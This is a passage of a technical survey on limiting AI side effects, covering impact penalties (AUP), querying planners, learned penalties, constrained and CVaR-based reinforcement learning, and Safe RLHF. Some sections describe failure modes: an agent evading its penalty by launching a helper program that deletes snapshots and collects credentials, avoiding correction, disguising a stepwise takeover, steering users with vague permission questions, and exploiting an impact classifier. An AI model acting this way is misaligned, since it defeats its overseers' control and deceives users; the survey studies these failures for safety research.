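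SafeLife is large by the standards of this research, but it is still a simulated grid game. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used levels from the same suite to test another method for limiting side effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* moves further from gridworlds by replacing the auxiliary Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions.

### An objective that arrives late

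In 2019, the story of the designer who corrects the reward was only a motivation. Turner and colleagues turn it into a mathematical problem in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. An agent and a human share an environment. The human knows the true reward function, while the agent knows only how probable each candidate is. At some later step the human reveals the true function, and the agent pursues it optimally from then on. The problem is to decide how the agent should act until then.

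A restaurant is in this position before it opens, when it prepares ingredients that suit many orders because it does not know what the first customer will want. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent's expected total splits into two parts. The first is the reward it collects while it waits, averaged over all the candidates. The second is its power, as defined in the power-seeking theorems, at the moment it learns which candidate is true. Power here means its average ability to pursue whichever candidate that turns out to be.

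The result becomes simpler if the human has the same probability p of revealing the reward at every step. The agent can then treat the problem as an ordinary MDP with discount factor (1 − p)γ and the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

R̄(s) is the average reward of state s over the candidates, and V̄(s) is the average optimal value from that state. This matters for computation because problems with hidden information are in general far harder to solve than MDPs.

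Suppose one state has an average reward of 1 and an average optimal value of 5, and another has 0.8 and 8. The second has the higher R′ when 3p > 0.2(1 − p), or p > 1/16. An agent that expects to be corrected in fewer than sixteen steps on average should give up some reward now to stay better able to pursue other objectives.

Rearranging the formula gives something close to an impact penalty. The agent receives its average reward minus p/(1 − p) times the amount by which its average optimal value falls short of a baseline policy's. The factor p/(1 − p) corresponds to λ in AUP, so a higher chance of correction in the near future calls for a heavier penalty.

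This model matches AUP only loosely. R′ rises with V̄, so the agent earns credit for gaining ability, whereas AUP penalises such gains. The reason for penalising them was that an agent might hide in the factory to avoid correction, which cannot happen in this model because nothing the agent does affects when the human makes the announcement. Turner and colleagues warn that maximising power may be a bad idea where the agent could block its own correction. They have not derived AUP or any other existing penalty as a solution to their problem, and they describe the choice of baseline and of absolute or one-sided change as "more of an art than a science".

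Their experiments return to Options and Damage, since SafeLife is too large for an exact solver. An AUP agent and an agent without a penalty each act for ten steps and then learn their true reward. Across 1,000 random true rewards, the AUP agent scored higher in 78% of cases in Options but only 49% in Damage, where the median difference was about zero. The researchers do not know why the two worlds differ. They also tried a true reward that favours the goal and penalises the side effect, and then its exact opposite. The AUP agent scored 472 and 495 points higher on the first, and only 2 and 20 points lower on the opposite.

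### A helper without the penalty

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. That leaves open what somebody or something else might achieve on its behalf. The objection is easiest to follow on the server:

1. The agent writes a separate program that pursues the task with no penalty, and starts it.
2. From then on, the agent does nothing and its penalty is zero at every step.
3. The program deletes snapshots and collects credentials. The stepwise baseline compares the agent's next action with waiting, and the program is running in both cases, so none of this counts as the agent's impact.

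The agent can be penalised only for the first step, starting the program. If the agent could direct the program towards the auxiliary rewards, starting it would greatly raise the agent's Q-values, so to avoid the penalty the agent must start a program it cannot direct. The program must also be designed to leave the agent's own abilities roughly unchanged. In online discussion of AUP, researchers disagreed about how much this second condition would restrict a powerful program. In *Low impact agency*, Naiff and Goel think the conditions are loose enough for the agent to escape the limit on power, and add that it might persuade a person to do the work instead of a program.

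They also conclude that helpers do not undermine a penalty on lost ability in the same direct way, because a helper cannot make up for a loss that is still measured in the agent itself. But they worry that the penalty could be undermined indirectly, since a sufficiently powerful agent has so many ways of achieving each listed goal that it can do great damage and still keep them all within its reach.

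A measure of the world's state, like Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables, treats the helper's effects the same as the agent's. That answers the objection if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, but this baseline brings back the incentive to offset. With a stepwise baseline, the helper is again present on both sides of the comparison. None of the gridworlds contained an action that builds a helper, so the experiments do not test this. Software agents that can start other programs have such an action from the beginning.

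### Many small steps

Penalising each action separately may miss the combined effect of a sequence of actions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent could win control of a large computer network in 100 steps, and that control would multiply its attainable value under every auxiliary reward by ten. Suppose also that the best policy for each auxiliary reward begins by winning control and earns no reward until then. At each of the 100 steps, doing nothing would postpone the same plan by one step, so with γ = 0.996 the penalty for the step is 1/0.996 − 1, or about 0.4% of the scale term. The penalties for the whole plan add up to about 0.4 before multiplication by λ. If the agent could take control in a single action, and would permanently lose the chance by waiting, the corresponding penalty would be 9.

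One reply, used in an early design for AUP, is to have the agent add up its penalties over a long period and refuse any plan that would exceed a fixed budget. The budget was measured in units of the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. This prevents an agent from spreading a large measured impact over many actions with small penalties, but if each penalty is understated, the total is too. Critics of the design described devices that an agent could build to make each step of a takeover appear to leave it with the same attainable value as the alternative. Longer rollouts help mainly when waiting would let the opportunity lapse.

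### Setting the penalty weight

In 2019 Turner and colleagues were more hopeful than Armstrong and Levinstein about lowering λ until the agent does something useful. In their gridworlds, λ had a convenient upper limit of 1, above which the agent never finishes. Reaching the goal ends the episode and makes every auxiliary Q-value zero, so the change equals the whole scale term and the agent's reward for finishing is 1 − λ. In the Options gridworld, small values of λ allowed side effects again.

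SafeLife had no such formula, and the useful range was narrow. The agent did well with a final λ of 0.1, was more cautious at 0.5, and stopped moving altogether as λ rose towards the highest values tested, 1 and 5. The schedule also mattered, because an agent that faced a high λ early in training settled on doing nothing before it had learned the task. Doubling the task reward requires doubling λ to get the same behaviour. In 2022 experiments by Turner and colleagues, when episodes continued after the agent reached its goal, it could collect reward for many steps while incurring the same penalty, so the researchers had to shrink the task reward.

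Naiff and Goel see a deeper problem with lowering λ gradually. The designer has to notice when the agent leaves the safe range, but the agent may foresee a long-term effect that the designer doesn't. A run of harmless trials would then be weak evidence that the next value of λ is safe. The formula p/(1 − p) also depends on guesswork, since it replaces a guess about λ with guesses about when the correction will come and which rewards are plausible.

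They suggest borrowing from finance, where an investor weighs expected return against risk. A designer could at least rule out any action if another offers as much value with less impact. This would remove needlessly destructive plans without choosing λ. The agent would still need a way to decide how much impact to accept for more value among the remaining actions. For example, it might have to decide whether to restrain a person who might be about to commit a crime, when the value of doing so is doubtful and the impact is certainly high.

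### Useful work that changes a lot

Building a factory or developing a medicine changes what many people can do, including whoever does the work. An agent penalised for every gain in ability may therefore refuse the jobs people most want a capable agent to do. *Low impact agency* illustrates the aim of low impact with a task that Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, which is to put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate and do nothing else. No existing technology can do this, so an agent would presumably have to invent one, and the invention would increase its ability to achieve many other goals.

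Defenders of AUP reply that most realistic tasks have good solutions that don't require much additional power. A designer can also choose auxiliary rewards that relate to the job. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot that first learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. The Q-values from those lessons become the auxiliary rewards for a more ambitious task, so the robot is penalised for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, and receives only a small penalty for changes that affect none of these. The researchers did not test this idea, and it loses part of the appeal of random rewards, because somebody must again decide which abilities matter.

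Naiff and Goel think AUP confuses impact with usefulness to an agent, and propose learning impact from people's ratings instead. They expect this to be easier than learning everything people value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a large event. When people disagree about the size of an effect, the agent can use the highest estimate, since overestimating only makes it forgo some useful work. The ratings need to be accurate mainly for small impacts, as long as they keep the agent away from large ones.

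A learned measure would still depend on the agent's predictions. The agent would gain as much from lowering its penalty by changing its beliefs about its effects as by actually reducing those effects. Naiff and Goel found almost no research on this problem for impact penalties. They suggest training a separate classifier of impact, so that learning from the ratings does not alter the agent's model of the world, but they expect that the agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

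## Planners that ask which changes are permitted

The owner of a room usually knows whether the carpet may get dirty and can quickly say so. General impact measures are designed to work without that knowledge. In other methods, the planner gets it by asking which changes are acceptable or by learning from people's reactions how heavily to penalize each change.

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe the world by its features, such as the position of a door or the cleanliness of a carpet. The planner may change free features, must never change locked ones, and does not know whether the rest are free or locked. It treats each unknown feature as locked until the user answers a question about it. The planner therefore will not break a vase the user forgot to mention, as long as the model has a feature for it. The softbot, by contrast,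 could change anything its user had not listed.

The planner looks for the plan that maximises

Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), with x(s, a) = 0 in every state s where a locked or unknown feature has changed

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the plan takes a in s. The condition is a hard constraint, and each "yes" from the user removes part of it.

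### Finding the questions worth asking

In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet. The others go through door 2, which is closed, and the robot must also move box 1, move box 2, or take a longer path around all the boxes. The room has one carpet, three boxes and three doors, and the robot does not know which of these seven things it may change. It narrows them down as follows:

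1. It assumes that every unknown feature is free and finds the best plan. This plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves box 1 and opens door 2, so both of these are relevant too.
3. It locks other combinations of the relevant features until no new feature turns up. It skips any combination for which it already has the best plan.

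The robot finds four plans and four relevant features, which are the carpet, door 2, box 1 and box 2. It had to consider only 5 of the 16 combinations of these features. It never asks about box 3 or the other two doors because no answer about them could change what it does.

Zhang and colleagues then let the robot interrupt the user once, with a question about at most k features. Suppose it already knows a detour that changes nothing and takes 20 minutes. The carpet route takes 6 minutes, moving box 1 takes 9, moving box 2 takes 10, and walking around the boxes takes 14. (The detour and all the times are invented.) The regret of a question is the most time the robot could lose by asking it instead of another question of the same size. For k = 2, the regrets are:

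| Features in the question | Worst case | Robot's time | Time after the best other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet and door 2 | only box 1 and door 2 are free | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| carpet and either box | only box 1 and door 2 are free | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| any two without the carpet | only the carpet is free | 20 | 6 | 14 |

The robot asks about the carpet and door 2, although no plan needs both.

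In tests on 1,500 random rooms with ten carpets each, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm always found a question with the lowest possible regret, and it took less computing time than an exhaustive search. A greedy method did about as well when k, the number of carpets the robot could ask about, was small, but it fell behind as k grew. The difference was largest when k was four and all ten carpets were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, the choice of question hardly mattered.

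The researchers also consider features that the robot may change if it later restores them, a condition much like the softbot's restore rule. The greedy method then uses both parts of its question to ask about door 2: whether it is locked and whether the robot must close it again. Their own algorithm asks about door 2 and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step.

A planner that is allowed to change a disk quota could still raise it with the administrator's credential, unless the model has a separate feature for using that credential.

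### Asking until a plan is safe or impossible

The 2018 method for choosing questions assumes that the robot already has a safe plan and wants a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop this assumption. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user.

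One of their examples has two routes. Both change feature A, the upper one also changes B, and the lower one also changes C. The robot believes that A is free with probability 0.5, and B and C with probability 0.6 each. It seems natural to start with the feature most likely to bring a "yes", but this takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with A takes only 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes at once:

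1 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.7

To find such questions without comparing every possible sequence, the robot scores each feature by the share of plans a "no" would rule out and the share of obstacles a "yes" would remove. An obstacle is a minimal set of features that would block every plan if all of them were locked. This example has two obstacles, {A} and {B, C}. A "yes" about A removes one of the two obstacles and a "no" rules out both plans, so A scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. B and C each score 0.5.

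This score can lead the robot to ask more questions than necessary when a safe plan is unlikely. If A is free with probability 0.9 and B and C are each free with probability 0.1, the robot still starts with A and needs 2.71 questions on average. With a second score that also accounts for how likely a safe plan is, the robot starts with B and needs 2.09.

In rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, choosing questions by either score kept the average number of questions close to the minimum possible, which was roughly two or three. With 14 carpets, computing the optimal question took about 41 seconds each time, far longer than computing either score. In larger rooms, the robot may have to work from an incomplete list of plans. It may then ask worse questions, but its final plan still changes only features that the user has declared free.

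### A learned penalty and a limited sacrifice

A user may prefer a slightly dirty rug to a robot that refuses to work or takes ten times as long. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that learns how bad each side effect is, then gives up a limited amount of task performance to reduce side effects.

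The agent begins with no knowledge of its side effects. It collects feedback, trains a model to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and plans again with the ranked objective from the full-disk example, which puts the task first. If V₁(π) is the expected task reward of policy π and V₁\* is the highest possible, the agent chooses

the π with the lowest expected penalty, subject to V₁\* − V₁(π) ≤ δ

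Here δ is the slack. With invented numbers, an agent pushing a box might have three routes:

| Route | Minutes | Learned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| straight over the rug | 20 | 30 |
| over one corner of the rug | 22 | 5 |
| around the rug | 26 | 0 |

With no slack, the agent goes straight over the rug. A slack of 15% allows three extra minutes, so the agent crosses the corner instead. Going around the rug requires six minutes of slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate this figure by disabling every action with a side effect, planning again and comparing the two task values. If no route is left, the required slack is infinite.

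For a given slack, multiplying every penalty by ten would not change the chosen route, though it might if the planner used a penalty weight λ instead. But the agent uses the slack even for tiny reductions in penalty. With six minutes available, it would go around the rug even if crossing the corner carried a penalty of only 0.01.

The planning method turns the total slack δ into a limit for each decision by keeping only actions whose task Q-value is within (1 − γ) · δ of the best. With γ = 0.95 and a slack of 20, each decision may lose at most 1. This keeps the total loss within the slack, but taken literally it also rejects a single decision that loses 2, even if the agent gives up nothing else.

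### What different kinds of feedback teach

The researchers tested the method in two simulated worlds of 15 by 15 squares. In one, an agent pushes a box across a floor, which causes mild damage (penalty 5) on some surfaces and severe damage (penalty 10) on others. In the other, a car drives through puddles. Each fast move adds 1 to the total the planner minimizes, and each slow move adds 2. But driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which counts as a severe side effect if pedestrians are nearby. The researchers also simulated the feedback.

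| Feedback | What the person does | Result when side effects are avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| exact penalties | states the penalty for randomly chosen actions | large reduction after 500 answers |
| strict approval | rejects every action with a side effect | large reduction after 500 answers |
| lenient approval | rejects only severe side effects | the agent does not learn about mild ones |
| corrections | watches the agent and replaces bad actions | needs few answers |
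| demonstrations | performs the whole task | more of them do not always help, but better than no feedback |

Corrections require few answers from the person, but the person has to watch the agent constantly. They also mislead the agent because it assumes that every action except the correction was unacceptable. Demonstrations cause a similar error. If the person takes one of two equally good routes, the agent marks the other as harmful wherever its own plan followed it.

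Strict approval did worse when the agent could not avoid side effects, because it treats mild and severe ones alike. When the agent could avoid them, the average penalty tended to fall as the researchers raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum, and the task cost rose only slightly. These tests used 7,000 answers for each kind of human feedback, which few people would be willing to give.

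The agent must also be able to represent the cause of the damage. When the researchers removed the type of surface from the box-pushing agent's description of the world, the agent could tell only whether it was pushing the box. It then received both good and bad reactions in situations it could not tell apart, and it learned much less.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) aims to reduce the person's effort by mixing feedback formats. The robot groups similar states and asks more often in groups where its earlier predictions were wrong. It favours formats that the person is likely to answer, that take little effort and that it has learned well from, but sometimes tries ones it has rarely used. Anand and Saisubramanian report that the robot learns efficiently in simulation. The method assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, but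 even accurate answers can produce false labels. When the robot asks which of two safe actions is safer, the person picks one at random and the robot marks the other as unacceptable.

### Changing the room instead of the plan

If a rug covers the whole floor, no amount of feedback will help the agent find a clean route. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a person could cover the rug with a protective sheet, which they call environment shaping. The agent shows a few examples of how it would do the task, and the person estimates the damage. An algorithm then picks the change with the highest utility:

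utility = reduction in penalty − cost of the change

In the box-pushing world, each push over the rug has a penalty of 5. Covering the rug with a sheet reduces the change's utility by 0.2 per unit of area, and removing the rug reduces it by 0.4 per unit. For a hypothetical rug of 10 units that the agent crosses three times, either change avoids a penalty of 15, so covering the rug has a utility of 15 − 2 = 13 and removing it has a utility of 15 − 4 = 11. The agent then plans again, and the algorithm rejects the change if the agent can no longer do the task within its slack.

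With 24 possible changes, the algorithm eliminated the side effects after at most five examples of the agent's route. In a driving world with potholes, it needed ten examples. With only four possible changes there, it reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. An agent that learned from 500 approvals failed in the box-pushing world, but it was at a disadvantage because it had no slack and could not represent the cause of the damage.

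Shaping also needs someone who can make the change and predict what the agent will do next. A permanent change may interfere with other tasks or with other agents in the same place.

### Harms that nobody mentions

Zhang and colleagues' robot can get by with a few questions because each answer applies to a feature everywhere the robot encounters it. The user still has to understand the questions, and Saisubramanian and colleagues write in their survey that representing states and actions in ways people can interpret is largely an open problem.

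The two approaches differ most in how they treat anything nobody has discussed. A robot that locks unknown features leaves them alone, while an agent that learns penalties starts by assuming that its actions are harmless. If one in a thousand of its possible actions causes harm, 500 randomly chosen questions will miss every harmful one about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). An agent that learns by exploring mostly sees states near its original route, so a detour could take it somewhere it has learned nothing about. In these tests, though, seeing the states near the route was often enough.

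Locking does not protect against a harm that the model omits and the user overlooks. For example, the user might let the robot leave a door open, forgetting that the cat will get out.

### When no permitted plan exists

If every plan would change at least one feature that the user has locked, the 2020 robot stops. An agent with a slack continues and does as little damage as the slack allows. Stopping is the better default when a plan would delete something irreversibly, but continuing may suit a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner has already accepted a few marks on the floor.

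Researchers now test similar choices in language-model agents, which act through software tools. Under the grading rules of *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent that receives contradictory constraints must point out the contradiction and ask for clarification. An agent fails if it drops one constraint without saying so. For a dangerous request, the agent may also do the safe parts and refuse the rest.

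A prompt in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tells an agent to quit unless it can rule out negative consequences for at least one possible next action or can safely gather more information. This resembles the 2020 robot's stopping rule, except that a language model judges what is safe and nobody supplies a list of features.

### Answers that the agent can influence

In both of Zhang and colleagues' methods, the user's answers are fixed facts about what the user wants. The robot chooses its questions to save time or reduce interruptions, and a "no" permanently locks the feature, so the robot cannot keep asking until the user gives in. These protections disappear if a designer lets one planner choose both the questions and the task actions to maximise task reward. Suppose a task worth 10 requires permission to delete something, and the user agrees half the time when the deletion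 is described plainly but 90% of the time when it is described vaguely. The vague question then has an expected reward of 9, compared with 5 for the plain one, so the planner asks the vague question.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which the agent proposes an action and a separate component, the mediator, writes the request for confirmation from the exact action and the current data. Each confirmation permits one execution, and any change to the action or its consequences requires a new confirmation. A customer's reason for cancelling supplies missing information but does not authorise the cancellation. The agent still decides which action to propose, so it may have other ways to influence the customer.

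An agent can also apply a truthful answer too broadly. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a file she added that morning without checking with her first. The agent saves a note for later sessions that she prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", although she had said nothing about irreversible actions in general. In Zhang and colleagues' model, her answer would have freed only the feature in question.

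### Deciding when to ask

A language-model agent usually has no list of locked features, so it must judge for itself when to ask. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for supervising agents that browse the web and write code. The system requires approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful or impactful, such as submitting a form or making a purchase, but not for an ordinary web search. It asks about impactful actions instead of adding a penalty for them when scoring the plan.

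*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios in which each model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Forty-eight pairs of scenarios were meant to differ in only one feature. The models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action, but only 17 to 63 points less often when the action was irreversible. They therefore responded more strongly to missing permission than to this kind of impact, though the irreversibility comparison is less clean because some of its pairs also differed in other ways.

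The models' judgments of proposed actions poorly predicted what they did with tools. All ten models stopped to ask less often when they carried out the task themselves, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The correct rate is uncertain because the three people who labelled the scenarios often disagreed. In 8 of the 12 cases where the user had not requested the action, most of the labellers would still have let the agent act.

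Written rules removed most of the difficulty. When a policy stated which actions needed permission, the three models Pochampally tested on it scored between 97.3% and 100%, averaged over the kinds of correct decision. An explicit list of free and locked changes may therefore work better than telling an agent to ask when in doubt, if someone can write a list that covers the case.

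## Budgets and tail-risk terms for rare disasters

A list of permitted changes may permit a planner to restart a shared database, but a plain yes or no does not account for a small chance that the restart destroys data. In an invented example, restarting saves 15 units of work and has a 1% chance of causing damage equal to 1,000 units. The expected damage is 10 units, so a planner that minimises expected loss restarts the database, although the owner might well prefer doing the 15 units of work to risking the damage.

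Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average damage over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the worst 5% of outcomes here, one in five is a disaster with damage of 1,000 and the rest do no damage, so the average is 200. If the objective includes a penalty of 200 for the restart, the planner does the work instead of restarting.

### Four prices for one risk

Let S be the expected saving, D the uncertain damage and E[D] its average. A designer can put the risk into the objective in four ways.

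| Form | What the planner does | When it always restarts the database |
|---|---|---|
| fixed penalty | maximises S − λ · E[D] | λ below 1.5 |
| budget on expected harm | maximises S, subject to E[D] ≤ d | d of 10 or more |
| chance constraint | maximises S, subject to P(D ≥ C) ≤ δ | δ of 1% or more, for any C up to 1,000 |
| CVaR penalty | maximises S − CVaR(D) | only if the "worst fraction" is more than two thirds of all outcomes |

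Researchers call an MDP with a budget on expected harm a constrained MDP. A designer can also limit CVaR instead of penalizing it in the objective.

The four forms disagree most about risks that have the same expected damage:

| Risk | Expected damage | Chance of damage | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 100 | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 1% chance of losing 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 200 |
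| 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% | 200 |

A chance constraint with C = 100 ranks the million-unit disaster as the safest of the three because it doesn't measure how far the damage exceeds C. CVaR does better but doesn't separate the last two rows. For any single loss with a probability below 5%, the 5% CVaR is the expected damage times 20, so it has the same effect as a penalty weight of 20. In the full-disk example, where one plan risked 5,000 and the other 500, both plans have a 5% CVaR of 100. The designer would have to use a CVaR level below 1% to tell them apart.

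### How a budget becomes a penalty weight

Learning algorithms usually handle a budget by turning it back into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The weight λ is then a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of experience, the algorithm updates it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured damage − d))

Here η is a step size. The penalty gets heavier when the damage is over budget and lighter when it is under.

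Suppose the budget for the database is d = 5 and η is 0.08. At λ = 0 the planner restarts. The expected damage of 10 is 5 over budget, so λ rises by 0.4. After four rounds λ is 1.6, so the penalty is 16 and the planner stops restarting. The expected damage falls to 0, λ drops to 1.2, and the planner restarts again. From then on the planner alternates between restarting and not restarting, which keeps the average expected damage at 5.

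No fixed weight would produce the policy the designer wants, which is to restart at random half the time. Below 1.5 the planner always restarts, and above 1.5 it never does. At exactly 1.5 every policy scores the same, including the designer's.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a patrol task with three regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in the middle one, which it has to leave after every step. With weights below 1 on the outer regions, it spends half its time in the middle. If either weight is above 1, it stays permanently in the outer region with the larger weight. With both weights at 1, all policies tie. The correct weights give the right value for the best achievable reward, but they do not identify the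 policy that achieves it.

A designer therefore cannot, in general, just stop training and deploy the current policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the agent the multipliers as part of its input and keep updating them after deployment. They ran a larger patrol task with four regions 100 times, for 200,000 steps each, and every run met its requirements. However, their guarantee covers only the average over an endless run and does not limit the harm in any one stretch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that such methods are no substitute for a hard safety filter.

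### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to compare these methods on a common set of tasks. It is now dated, but later benchmarks still follow its design. A simulated robot moves to a series of goals, presses a series of buttons or pushes a box. The robot is the simple Point, the wheeled Car or the four-legged Doggo. Its surroundings contain danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving "gremlins". The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode.

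Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for budgets over fixed penalties because a designer cannot work out before training which penalty weight corresponds to a given safety requirement. They counted the steps with an unsafe contact and set a budget of 25 such steps per 1,000-step episode.

They compared two standard learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with versions of each that use a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty at every update using a local approximation of reward and cost. The table gives averages over 18 environments, scaled so that PPO's result is 1.

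| Method | Task reward | Cost above the budget at the end | Cost over the whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier methods came close to the budget but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the budget almost everywhere, which contradicted earlier results from its developers. Ray and colleagues attribute the overruns to errors in CPO's approximations. With Doggo, the multiplier methods earned at most about 5% of PPO's reward, although the unconstrained algorithms had learned to walk. The researchers tuned each algorithm by hand and caution that the results may not reflect the best performance of any of them.

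Safety Gym provides little evidence about rare disasters. Its budget allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps, so the agents had many accidents to learn from. Because the budget applies to the average across episodes, an agent could also meet it by avoiding every hazard in 39 episodes and spending all of the fortieth in a danger zone.

### Later benchmarks

The ranking did not hold in later tests. In the velocity tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), all the constrained algorithms stayed within the limit on average, and PPO with a multiplier reduced cost by 98% but lost 45% of the reward. Its cost also swung around the limit more visibly than CPO's. A controller that smooths changes in the multiplier reduced the swings. *SteinGate* (2026), which introduces a method sensitive to the tail of the cost distribution, reports that in its tests the multiplier methods persistently exceeded the limit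 and CPO ran close to it or above it.

Rare disasters need small budgets, which are harder to learn under. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raised the cost limit to 0.5 in its experiments because PPO with a multiplier and CPO seemed to struggle with lower limits. Even then, neither converged within a million steps on four of the six small test problems. On the other two, CPO reached a good policy roughly within the limit, while PPO with a multiplier failed.

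*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes constrained MDPs for limiting only the total cost of a run, which allows a very dangerous moment if the rest of the run is safe. A separate limit for every state prevents this, but a single multiplier cannot enforce such limits because it gives the penalty the same weight in every state.

### Training language models under a budget

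Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. A variant called Safe RLHF learns two scores from these comparisons, a reward r for helpfulness and a cost c for harmfulness. It then maximises

E[r] − β · (departure from the starting model), subject to E[c] ≤ τ

The β term also helps with the ties described above, because it leaves a single best policy at each value of the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method for such problems in which the last policy itself converges, so a developer can stop training and use it.

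Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) trains a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to lower costs across the whole distribution, with adjustable weight on the worst responses. With CVaR weights, 97% of the model's responses were safe, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF. The CVaR version had a higher average cost but a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF, and it did worse in helpfulness comparisons.

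The 97% comes from the same cost model used in training. On HarmBench, a set of attack prompts from outside the training data, an independent model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Weights that rise exponentially towards the worst responses did better, with responses judged less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 28.0% of prompts and more harmful on 19.9%.

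Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint to preserve a model's safety training during later fine-tuning. They first prove that low average damage does not rule out frequent failures. If the damage is slightly more than τ with probability α and zero otherwise, the average stays below μ as long as ατ is less than μ. When damage is never negative, an average below μ still limits the chance of exceeding τ to at most μ/τ. But a model can improve on some safety examples during fine-tuning, which counts as negative damage, and those improvements can offset any number of failures in the average.

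Their constraint allows at most 5% of 5,000 safety examples to get worse by more than a set amount, measured by how likely the model is to produce the stored safe answer. A yes-or-no count gives a learning algorithm no direction in which to improve, so they replace it with a ramp. An example that gets worse by exactly the set amount counts as one violation, an example that gets worse by twice that amount counts as two, and an example that doesn't get worse counts as zero. If an update would break the constraint, the algorithm makes the smallest correction that keeps the update within it.

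They then fine-tuned models on data to which they had added many harmful answers. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on judging the sentiment of film reviews and solving school mathematics problems.

| Model | Harmful responses after sentiment task | Sentiment accuracy | Harmful responses after mathematics task | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
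| ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| with chance constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint kept harm at its old level, with a small trade-off in one task and a large one in the other. Like an impact penalty, it measures change from a baseline, so it preserves the baseline's faults. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the test prompts before fine-tuning and 77.6% after constrained fine-tuning on the sentiment task.

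### Disasters that have never happened

All four forms need an estimate of how likely the disaster is. After restarting the database 100 times, the planner has a 37% chance of never having seen it fail. If it has seen no failures and estimates the risk from its own record, the estimate is zero, and no penalty or budget has any effect. CVaR does tolerate smaller underestimates. A planner with a 5% CVaR penalty refuses the restart as long as its estimate is above 0.075%, whereas one that minimises expected cost refuses only above 1.5%.

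A multiplier that responds to actual damage also fails to account for a rare disaster before it happens. In the database example, it stays at 0 until the first disaster, which raises it to 79.6 in one step. The planner then chooses not to restart for the next 196 rounds, although the risk has not changed. Ray and colleagues point out that the standard algorithms in their comparison must likewise keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They see more promise in agents with a memory of past events or a model of the world.

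CVaR makes learning slower still. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that simple sampling discards everything outside the tail, which for the worst 5% means 95% of the data. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids this problem in evaluation by altering a model's internal activations to create a similar but less safe version. Harmful outputs appear more often in this version, and the method uses them to estimate the original model's rate. It can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful output about 95% of the time. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000 harmful outputs. The method still requires someone to be able to recognise the harm, so it does not help with kinds of damage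 that nobody has thought of.

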